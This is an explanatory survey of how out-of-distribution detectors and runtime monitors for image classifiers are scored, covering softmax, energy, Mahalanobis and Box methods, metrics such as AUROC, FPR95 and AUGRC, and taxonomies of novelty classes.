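# Testing out-of-distribution detectors class by class: how to build a hierarchy of novelty and why one average score misleads

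## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution detector checks, while a neural network is in use, whether an input differs from the data the network learned from. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, or ID. Inputs that differ from the training data in content, appearance or both are out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learned to read traffic signs from pictures taken in Nevada and then receives a sign in the rain, a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant on it. All three are OOD, but a detector that flags the billboard may miss the sign in the rain.

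Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the largest $p_i$. The $p_i$ must add up to 1 and no label means "none of these", so a classifier with the labels cat, dog and truck will assign one of those three to a photograph of a teapot.

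The softmax values often don't spread out evenly across the labels when the picture is strange. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the winning label received 91% on average. On real digits that the classifier got wrong, the average was 86%.

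Part of the trouble is the exponential, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. Softmax also depends only on those gaps, so logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −3 (about 99.9% for the first label), although every logit in the second set is five lower. If familiar inputs tend to produce higher logits overall, softmax discards that information.

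### Turning a network into a score

A detector is a function that gives each input a score, higher for inputs that look less like the training data. Most detectors calculate the score from numbers the classifier already produces, either at its output or in its hidden layers. A monitor is a detector that runs beside a network in use and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it passes on the classifier's label.

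The simplest detector, and still the usual baseline, is the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It gives an input a higher score when the classifier's winning probability is lower. This can work even though a digit classifier gave noise a winning probability of 91%, because a detector needs only to put inputs in the right order, and most real digits get a higher winning probability than that.

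Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the winning probability with an energy score, $E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, which keeps the overall level of the logits. For the two sets of logits above, the energies are about −10 and −5. In a real example from the paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a winning probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

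*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, which keeps the winning probability as the score but changes how it is calculated. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (1,000 in one of the paper's settings) before applying softmax, and it shifts each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability. The shift tends to raise this probability more for ID pictures than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

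Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that OOD pictures produce unusually high values in a few units of the next-to-last layer, which inflate the classifier's confidence. Their method clips every value in that layer at a ceiling, chosen so that 90% of the values from ID pictures fall below it, and then calculates a score as before, by default the energy.

Two more detectors ignore the logits and measure distance using features, the numbers that represent each picture in the network's hidden layers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the training features of each label. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest distribution, $\min_c (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$, where $f$ holds the input's features, $\mu_c$ is the centre of the distribution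 for label $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features spread around their centres. A deviation from the centre therefore adds more to the score in directions where the training features vary little.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on their features and found that the features did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their nearest-neighbour detector does not assume one. It scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th closest training picture, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

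The last two come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks programs against precise specifications. The Box monitor of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, records the lowest and highest values that each watched neuron took on training inputs with a given label. In their toy example, one label's two neurons ranged from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network gives a new input that label and the first neuron's value is 0.2, the input lies outside the box and the monitor rejects it. In practice, they first group the training values into clusters, so a label can have several boxes. According to Monitizer's *Implemented Monitors*, the Gaussian monitor fits a Gaussian distribution to the neurons' values instead of a hard range and looks for departures from it.

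Unlike the other monitors, the Box monitor only accepts or rejects an input, with no single threshold to adjust. Azeem and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison by AUROC, which requires graded scores.

### Ten inputs, scored

Researchers test a detector by running it on inputs already known to be in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD) and counting its mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is misleading when one group is far more common than the other, because always guessing the common group scores well. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The standard measures therefore treat the two groups separately.

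Take ten invented scores, five from each group:

- ID inputs: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8
- OOD inputs: 4, 6, 7, 9, 10

The detector is decent but imperfect. One familiar input scores 8, perhaps because it is a badly lit photograph, and one foreign input scores only 4.

Set the threshold at 5, so that any score above 5 raises an alarm. Four of the five OOD inputs do so (6, 7, 9 and 10). The detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm, is 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. One ID input, the 8, also raises an alarm, so the false alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that raise one, is 20%. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

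| Alarm if the score is above | Detection rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The right row depends on how the detector is used. A hospital might accept the first, while a factory line that halts at every alarm might need the third.

The rates depend on the threshold, so papers usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. With five inputs in each group, there are 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 outscores three ID inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those with 9 and 10 outscore all five. The OOD input scores higher in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the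 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84, which many papers would print as 84. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it is a miss rate, and lower is better. With only five ID inputs, accepting four gives 80%, so the threshold must be 8 to accept all five. Three of the five OOD inputs (those scoring 4, 6 and 7) then pass as normal, and FPR95 is 60%. In a real test with thousands of ID inputs, the threshold can be set to accept very close to 95% of them.

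The same ten scores give a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.84 and a poor-sounding FPR95 of 60%. Both figures are correct. One ID input, with a score of 8, is ranked wrongly in only three of the 25 pairs that AUROC counts, but it raises the FPR95 threshold above two OOD inputs that a threshold of 5 would have caught.

### Which group is "positive"?

FPR stands for "false positive rate". Papers differ on which group counts as positive, and the choice reverses the meaning of the term.

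Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts. The definition of FPR95 above uses this convention, as do Liu and colleagues, the ReAct paper and the nearest-neighbour paper. Lee and colleagues also count ID as positive but report the complement of FPR95, the share of OOD inputs detected when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. They report 90.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred-label relative of CIFAR-10) and tested on LSUN, a set of scene images, which is equivalent to an FPR95 of 9.1%.

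*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the opposite convention, in which OOD inputs are positive and a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the ten-score example above, catching all five OOD inputs requires flagging everything that scores above 3, including the ID inputs with scores 5 and 8. FPR95 is therefore 40% rather than 60%. Both versions have the same name and lower is better in both, so readers can't tell from the look of a results table which one was used.

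*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad benchmark, treats OOD inputs as positive and defines its measure as the "false positive rate at 95% true negative rate". Taken literally, that is 5% for every detector, because the false positive rate and the true negative rate always add up to 100%. The wording is presumably a slip, but readers would have to check the code before comparing the benchmark's figures with another paper's.

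AUROC stays the same if one swaps the positive group and flips the sign of the scores, because every pairwise comparison is unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. The sign does matter when interpreting a threshold. Many papers give familiar inputs higher scores. Liu and colleagues use the negative of the energy for this reason, and the monitors that Azeem and colleagues describe raise an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

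### A few foreign datasets and an average

A test also needs OOD inputs, which researchers for years took from existing datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into OOD test sets. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their MNIST classifier on five sets of OOD inputs: handwritten letters and other characters, printed letters, black-and-white photographs, and two kinds of random noise. The AUROC ranged from 85 for the printed letters to 99 for one kind of noise. The last row of their results, labelled "All", gives 91 for the five sets pooled.

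Later papers often used the same layout. In the energy paper, Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, tested on six other datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes, and put an average in the bottom row. The ReAct paper tested a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, on four other datasets and included an "Average" column. Both abstracts highlight the average improvement, with the energy paper reporting an FPR95 18.03 points lower than the softmax baseline's and the ReAct paper reporting one 25.05 points lower than the previous best method's. Hendrycks and colleagues give only averages in their main tables and put the results for individual datasets in an appendix.

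Averaging a detector's scores over several datasets takes little effort, is easy for anyone to repeat, and is better than testing on only one. Its most obvious weakness is that papers choose different datasets. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets of more than a hundred papers and found no consistent pattern, so one paper's average often can't be compared with another's.

A more basic problem is that two detectors tested on the same datasets can have nearly the same average score but miss different inputs. In the nearest-neighbour paper, Sun and colleagues compare detectors on a CIFAR-10 network with five out-of-distribution datasets. The Mahalanobis detector has an average FPR95 of 37.94% and the energy detector 38.02%. Yet the Mahalanobis detector accepts 9% of the house numbers as normal and 68% of LSUN-C, a set of small crops from pictures of scenes, while the energy detector accepts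 54% of the house numbers and 10% of the crops. Anyone choosing between the two would want to know about this difference, and the average doesn't show it.

The separate columns answer that only in part, because names like "SVHN" and "LSUN-C" identify image collections without specifying how their images differ from the training data. A house number differs from a CIFAR-10 picture in subject, and very likely in colour, framing and sharpness too, so a miss rate of 54% doesn't show which of these differences the detector missed. To find out, a tester has to know beforehand how each test input differs from the training data.

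## Deciding what counts as a miss

A tester who knows exactly how an input differs from the training data must still decide whether the monitor should raise an alarm. For example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs may correctly answer "cat" when shown a slightly blurred picture of a cat, even though the input is unfamiliar. The same classifier may wrongly answer "ship" when shown a sharp, ordinary picture of a frog, much like those it trained on.

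A monitor that accepts the cat and flags the frog makes two mistakes if its job is to spot unfamiliar inputs, but none if its job is to catch the classifier's errors. AUROC and FPR95 can't be used to decide which job is right, because someone has to sort the inputs into two groups before either metric can be computed.

### Scoring a monitor by the network's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the real job is to catch errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

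$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label and $\Omega(x)$ is the true one. A perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside $D_f$. The definition depends on the network, not on its training data, so a picture can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another. Retraining a network can move a picture into or out of scope.

Networks tend to do worse on pictures unlike their training data, so the same inputs often meet both definitions. The cat and the frog each meet only one. A perfect OOD detector would flag the cat and throw away a correct answer, which makes the system less useful. It would also accept the frog and let an error through, which could make the system dangerous.

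Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. They brightened test pictures from CIFAR-10 by increasing factors and gave them to a network that got 93.7% of the originals right. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. A tester could reasonably start counting the pictures as out-of-distribution at any of these three factors. By contrast, checking whether the network's answer is right only requires comparing it with the label.

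### What a perfect OOD detector would let through

To find out how much the choice matters, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained objects the network had no label for, three contained test pictures that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes calculated to make a network fail. With two networks for each pairing, this gave 54 scenarios.

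They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where every picture came from, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. On the 18 scenarios with unseen objects, it caught a median of less than 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. It missed a larger share on the altered pictures and the adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct answers. It never rejected a correct answer on unseen objects, because a network can't correctly name something it has no label for.

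The 93% figure depends heavily on the mix of inputs. The CIFAR-10 network above gets 6.3% of ordinary test pictures wrong. Given 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 unseen objects, it makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 unseen objects, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Most systems in use probably receive far more familiar inputs than strange ones, so the published figure may well understate the problem. The figure supports the paper's first claim, that very good OOD results can make a system seem safer than it is.

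The second claim is that OOD results don't show which monitor best catches errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors: Mahalanobis, Box, maximum softmax probability, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. For every pair they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another over many paired results. The Box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out when they scored the same monitors on OOD detection. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see in the error-based results.

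This is good evidence that the two tests can give conflicting results, but weaker evidence about which monitor to use. The Wilcoxon tests show which monitor consistently performs better, but not by how much. For every monitor except Box, the researchers also used the threshold that gave the best balance of caught errors and correct alarms. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the inputs to reject.

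### Trying it out class by class

In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) applied the error-based definition using Monitizer, which sorts test pictures into classes such as noise and unseen objects. They removed every OOD picture that the network still labelled correctly and added a class of ordinary pictures that it mislabelled. They set each monitor's threshold so that 90% of the correctly labelled ordinary pictures raised no alarm.

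Their own monitor combines the Gaussian monitor with the Box monitor's clustering. It caught 21.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures that the network got wrong, and 49.9% of those in a dataset of German traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 figure is poor for a monitor that is allowed to flag one correct answer in ten. A conventional OOD test would have hidden this, because it treats all ordinary pictures as in-distribution and would have counted those catches as false alarms.

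The definition also affects how to build a monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds that adopts the error-based definition, notes that the training set usually contains pictures the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found 127 among the 50,000 training pictures of their CIFAR-10 network. A monitor that learns from all 50,000 therefore learns to treat some errors as normal. Leaving such pictures out takes almost no extra work, and when the researchers did so while fitting a simple Box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%. The share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%, although the statistical test found a slight decline.

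### Inputs without a right answer, and lucky answers

The error-based definition needs a true label, and some inputs don't have one. Guérin and colleagues count any answer to an unseen object as an error. That works for a dinosaur shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, because everyone can agree that it is a dinosaur and that CIFAR-10 has no dinosaur class. It works less well for random noise, which isn't a picture of anything. A tester who counts every answer to noise as an error has already judged that noise doesn't belong, and the definition was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

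Heavy distortion raises the same difficulty. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their dog pictures still counts as a dog at the highest brightness. They present this as a problem for OOD detection, but it is equally a problem for their own definition, because nobody can say whether "plane" is the wrong answer without being able to tell what the picture shows.

A further objection is that a correct answer may be luck. Suppose, crudely, that at the highest brightness the CIFAR-10 network either recognises the object or picks one of its ten labels at random. An accuracy of 37.9% then means that it recognised about 31% of the pictures and guessed another 7% correctly, so nearly one correct answer in five was a guess. Guesses are more often correct when there are fewer labels. On the same assumption, a third of the correct answers from a two-label classifier with 75% accuracy would be guesses.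 Scoring by errors counts an alarm on any of these lucky guesses as a false alarm, even though the alarm was justified.

This matters in practice for medical images. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then counted every photograph with ink or a chart as OOD, whatever the classifier answered. The lesion in such a photograph still has a true label, and a classifier with two labels will often get it right by chance, but a doctor would have little reason to trust that answer.

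One way to reduce the role of luck is to judge groups of images instead of single ones. Guérin and colleagues mention this option, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user has chosen. Lucky guesses then raise the group's accuracy only by a predictable amount. But Guérin and colleagues point out that this solves a different problem, because a monitor has to decide about one input at a time.

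The objections don't solve OOD detection's problem with the frog, since a monitor that ignores ordinary errors still lets them through. But they do suggest that one monitor may not be enough. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin and two of his earlier co-authors helped write, describes three complementary kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions the system was designed for, such as weather and position. The second looks for pictures that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. The third looks for signs that the network itself is failing. The researchers still want monitors to reject wrong predictions, but they accept that some inputs deserve attention because they could cause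 an error, even if the network handles them correctly.

### Counting altered pictures of known objects as normal

A different rule, based on what the picture shows, is that a monitor should flag semantic shift, such as an object the classifier has no label for, and accept covariate shift, such as blur or snow on a known object. The usual reason for accepting covariate shift is that the classifier should be able to handle the altered pictures. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector that combines several classifiers, gives this reason.

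*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also argues that engineers build and train image networks to keep their predictions the same when an object moves or its appearance changes slightly, so a detector that uses those predictions to find such changes works against the network's design. For example, the better a network ignores blur, the less its predictions will reveal about whether an image is blurred.

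Other researchers think detectors should catch covariate shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes this view because the shift can make a network's results unreliable, and it tests detectors on shifted data, including adversarial examples.

Full-spectrum evaluation applies the first view. The tester adds altered pictures of known objects to the in-distribution (ID) group, so any alarm on them counts as false. In the previous section's example, the ID inputs scored 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the OOD inputs scored 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the AUROC was 0.84. If the tester adds two blurred pictures of known objects, with scores of 7.5 and 9.5, to the ID group, the OOD input scores higher in 24 of the 35 pairs. The AUROC falls to 0.69, although the detector hasn't changed.

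Real detectors show drops of about this size. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, scored ten detectors on ImageNet in both ways, using the same five OOD datasets each time. For the full-spectrum test they added three sets of pictures of ImageNet's own objects to the ID group: a newly collected set, a set with corruptions such as noise and blur, and a set of artistic versions such as sketches and cartoons. They used two networks, a vision transformer (ViT) that learned from labelled pictures and DINOv2, which first learned from pictures without labels. The average AUROC fell for every detector on both networks. Four of the ten show the range, with AUROC in percent:

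| Detector | ViT, standard | ViT, full-spectrum | DINOv2, standard | DINOv2, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.98 | 67.50 | 80.57 | 66.54 |
| SHE (compares features with stored patterns) | 74.19 | 62.48 | 81.05 | 54.39 |
| CoRP (transforms features to separate ID from OOD) | 82.01 | 71.38 | 85.67 | 73.38 |
| OCO (the paper's own, checks which objects appear together) | 86.04 | 73.21 | 87.75 | 77.40 |

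Some detectors' rankings also changed. On ViT, CoRP was seventh of ten in the standard test and second in the full-spectrum one. On DINOv2, SHE fell from seventh to last. On the hardest of the five OOD datasets, SHE's AUROC with DINOv2 was 40.65, worse than chance, because it tended to rate altered pictures of known objects as more novel than pictures of unknown ones.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports similar drops. The energy detector's average AUROC fell from 84.03 to 66.67 on ImageNet, and from 87.51 to 58.96 on a version with 200 labels. The best of more than twenty detectors in the paper's full-spectrum tests averaged only 76.25 on ImageNet and 67.18 on the 200-label version.

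A low full-spectrum score shows that a detector reacts strongly to changes in appearance. Whether that is a fault depends on how well the classifier handles those changes. Dai and colleagues tested a classifier for 200 of ImageNet's labels, and it got 94.0% of the ordinary pictures right, 76.2% of the corrupted ones and only 44.8% of the artistic ones. A full-spectrum test counts every alarm on the artistic pictures as false, although the classifier mislabeled more than half of those pictures. By the error-based definition, most of those alarms could be correct.

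### Scoring the classifier and the monitor together

Even when a tester calculates AUROC for wrong answers against right ones, it measures only how well the monitor ranks the answers, not how many are wrong. Risk-coverage scoring accounts for both. The tester accepts predictions one by one, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores from the monitor, and records how many errors have been accepted so far.

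*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk as the share of those accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk plotted against coverage, and a lower value is better.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes replacing selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all inputs that the monitor accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, lies between 0 and 0.5, and again lower is better.

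A small invented example shows why the change matters. A classifier makes five predictions, three right and two wrong, and two monitors rank them from most to least trusted:

- Monitor A: wrong, right, right, right, wrong
- Monitor B: right, wrong, wrong, right, right

| Coverage | A: selective risk | A: generalised risk | B: selective risk | B: generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
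| 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Averaging each column of selective risks gives an AURC of about 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B, so B looks better. But A looks better on AUGRC, the area under the line joining the generalised risks, starting from zero at zero coverage, which is 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B. The two scores disagree because A's first prediction is wrong. At 20% coverage it is the only prediction the monitor has accepted, so selective risk is 100%, and the error still raises selective risk over the next few rows. Generalised risk always divides by all five inputs, so the same error never counts for more than a fifth.

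The AUGRC can also be worked out from two more familiar numbers:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy, and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. For Monitor A, accuracy is 0.6 and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.5, which gives 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. Random scores would do as well as A on average, and B does worse than random.

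The second term, 0.08 here, depends only on the classifier, so no monitor can remove it. A better classifier lowers it without any change to the monitor. The AUGRC therefore suits someone choosing a whole system, or comparing monitors on the same network and test set. A difference in AUGRC between two networks may have little to do with their monitors. The mix of test inputs also affects the AUGRC, because the classifier is bound to get unseen objects wrong.

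### The same inputs under each definition

The right choice depends on what happens after the alarm. If the alarm makes a car slow down or prompts a doctor to look again, catching errors is the most natural goal, and a needless alarm clearly wastes time. If the alarm is used to alert an engineer that a camera is out of focus or that the network needs new training data, unfamiliar input is worth detecting even when the classifier's answer is right. Full-spectrum evaluation suits a classifier already known to handle the altered pictures.

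Adversarial examples fit the full-spectrum rule badly. An adversarial picture of a cat still shows a cat, so under the rule a monitor should accept it, even though someone altered it to make the network fail. The table below has two rows for noise because a noisy picture of a known object keeps its label, while pure noise has no label.

| Input | Flag anything unfamiliar | Flag only wrong answers | Full-spectrum |
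|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a known object | Alarm | Alarm if the answer is wrong | No alarm |
| Pure random noise | Alarm | No true label, so the tester must decide | Alarm |
| Blurred picture of a known object | Alarm | Alarm if the answer is wrong | No alarm |
| Unseen object | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Unrelated image | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Adversarial example of a known object | Alarm | Alarm if the attack succeeds | No alarm |

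## Sorting unfamiliar inputs by kind

After deciding what counts as a miss, the tester sorts the test inputs into novelty classes, which are groups of OOD inputs that differ from the training data in the same way. Azeem and colleagues built a tree of these classes for Monitizer, based on the kinds of OOD data they found in earlier research. The tree is a convenient place to start because Monitizer has test data for each class.

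### The Monitizer tree

The tree first splits OOD data by where they come from. Generated data are ordinary pictures the tester has altered, and Monitizer can make them automatically from any dataset. Collected data come from other datasets, which someone has to choose by hand.

The perturbation branch of the generated data represents changes in the conditions in which a picture is taken. Monitizer changes the light or contrast, blurs the picture, inverts its colours or rotates it. The noise branch imitates a faulty sensor. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

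The remaining generated branch, wrong prediction, contains adversarial examples. Monitizer makes them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works out for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true label, $L$ the network's error and $\varepsilon$ the size of the shift. ODIN shifts pixels in much the same way, but towards the label the network already scores highest. Unlike a blurred picture, an FGSM picture depends on the network, so the tester needs a trained network to make one.

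The collected data also have three branches. Unseen-object pictures contain something the network has no label for but otherwise resemble the training data. Unseen-environment pictures show a known object in slightly different surroundings, such as a road in bad weather. New-world pictures, according to Monitizer's documentation, resemble nothing in the training data.

For a network trained on MNIST digits, the whole tree looks like this:

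| Origin | Novelty class | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Perturbation: light | Digits with changed brightness |
| Generated | Perturbation: contrast | Digits with changed contrast |
| Generated | Perturbation: blur | Blurred digits |
| Generated | Perturbation: inversion | Digits with light and dark swapped |
| Generated | Perturbation: rotation | Rotated digits |
| Generated | Noise: Gaussian | Digits with random changes to every pixel |
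| Generated | Noise: salt-and-pepper | Digits with scattered black and white pixels |
| Generated | Wrong prediction: adversarial example | Digits altered by FGSM |
| Collected | Unseen object | KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothes and shoes) |
| Collected | Unseen environment | SVHN (photographed house numbers) |
| Collected | New world | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and DTD (textures) |

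A dataset's place in the tree depends on the training data. For a network trained to recognize digits, house numbers are known objects in a new environment, and CIFAR-10 is a new world. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no labels for house numbers, and the related dataset CIFAR-100 supplies unseen objects for it, as long as the tester removes any labels the two datasets share.

Sorting inputs by kind sometimes requires checking individual pictures. German traffic signs count as a new world for a CIFAR-10 network, but one of them shows a truck, which is also a CIFAR-10 label. Azeem and colleagues leave that picture out, since "truck" would be a correct answer.

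FashionMNIST is a more doubtful case. Its pictures have the same small grey format as the digits, which is presumably why they count as unseen objects. But Azeem and colleagues also want an unseen object to be similar in shape to the known ones, and a shoe isn't shaped much like a digit, so another tester could reasonably call FashionMNIST a new world.

### Other ways to divide the same ground

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) uses five categories: novel classes, adversarial inputs, distributional shifts, noise and anomalies. Most have a close match in the tree. Distributional shifts, for example, include snow, fog and changes in brightness and contrast.

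Ferreira and colleagues use "anomaly" for sensor failures so severe that the image no longer means anything. An entirely black image is one example, since no label is right for it. They separate anomalies from noise because a noisy image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD around ImageNet, with twelve datasets and five types of shift. Novel classes, adversarial attacks and corruptions (blur, noise, snow and brightness) are already in the tree. The other two types are synthetic images from generative models and pictures that contain two or more objects the network knows. In their example, a system that looks for dangerous objects receives a picture of a knife and a hat, answers "hat", and so treats the picture as safe.

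In automated driving, the usual term is "corner case", meaning an unexpected situation on the road. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, give examples for a set of levels that they introduced in 2020:

- Pixel level: overexposure at the end of a tunnel, dead pixels, or a leaf on the windscreen
- Domain level: heavy snow, or a car from continental Europe arriving in Britain, where everyone drives on the left
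- Object level: a bear in the middle of a residential street
- Scene level: known things in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a crowd of demonstrators
- Scenario level: events that unfold over time, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer

The scenario level is hard to use in a test of image detectors. Breitenstein and colleagues note that a scenario may look normal in every single frame, and some of their scenarios, such as overtaking a cyclist, are dangerous but familiar. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) considers such scenarios less relevant to perception networks because the difficulty is in deciding how the car should behave, not in recognising what is there. It instead divides corner cases into semantic and covariate ones.

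The table below shows how the four schemes correspond. Some matches are approximate, and a dash means the scheme has no obvious category for the input.

| What is unusual | Azeem and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues | Breitenstein and colleagues | Guille-Escuret and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sensor fault | Noise | Noise | Pixel level | Corruptions |
| Light or weather | Perturbation or unseen environment | Distributional shifts | Pixel or domain level | Corruptions |
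| Picture with nothing left to recognise | – | Anomalies | Pixel level, in part | – |
| Deliberate attack | Wrong prediction | Adversarial inputs | – | Adversarial attacks |
| Object without a label | Unseen object | Novel classes | Object level | Novel classes |
| Known object in an odd place | Perhaps unseen environment | – | Scene level | – |
| Several known objects at once | – | – | Scene level, if the number is unusual | Multiple labels |
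| Computer-generated picture | – | – | – | Synthetic images |
| Events over time | – | – | Scenario level | – |

### Monitors that catch one kind and miss another

Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets. In three of the datasets, the unfamiliar pictures came from another collection, such as Belgian traffic signs for a network trained on German ones. The researchers made most of the other datasets by altering images from CIFAR-10 and the German collection, for instance by adding light or heavy snow.

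The monitors were ODIN, the Box monitor and ALOOC. ALOOC learns to reconstruct pictures of each known label and raises an alarm when a reconstruction differs too much from the original. Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong.

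Overall, the monitors did about as well as chance. None scored above 0.23 on novel classes or above 0.19 on FGSM pictures. ODIN had the best result on the most datasets, but the differences between the three monitors were not statistically significant.

ALOOC's results on weather are more interesting:

| Pictures | Heavy snow | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

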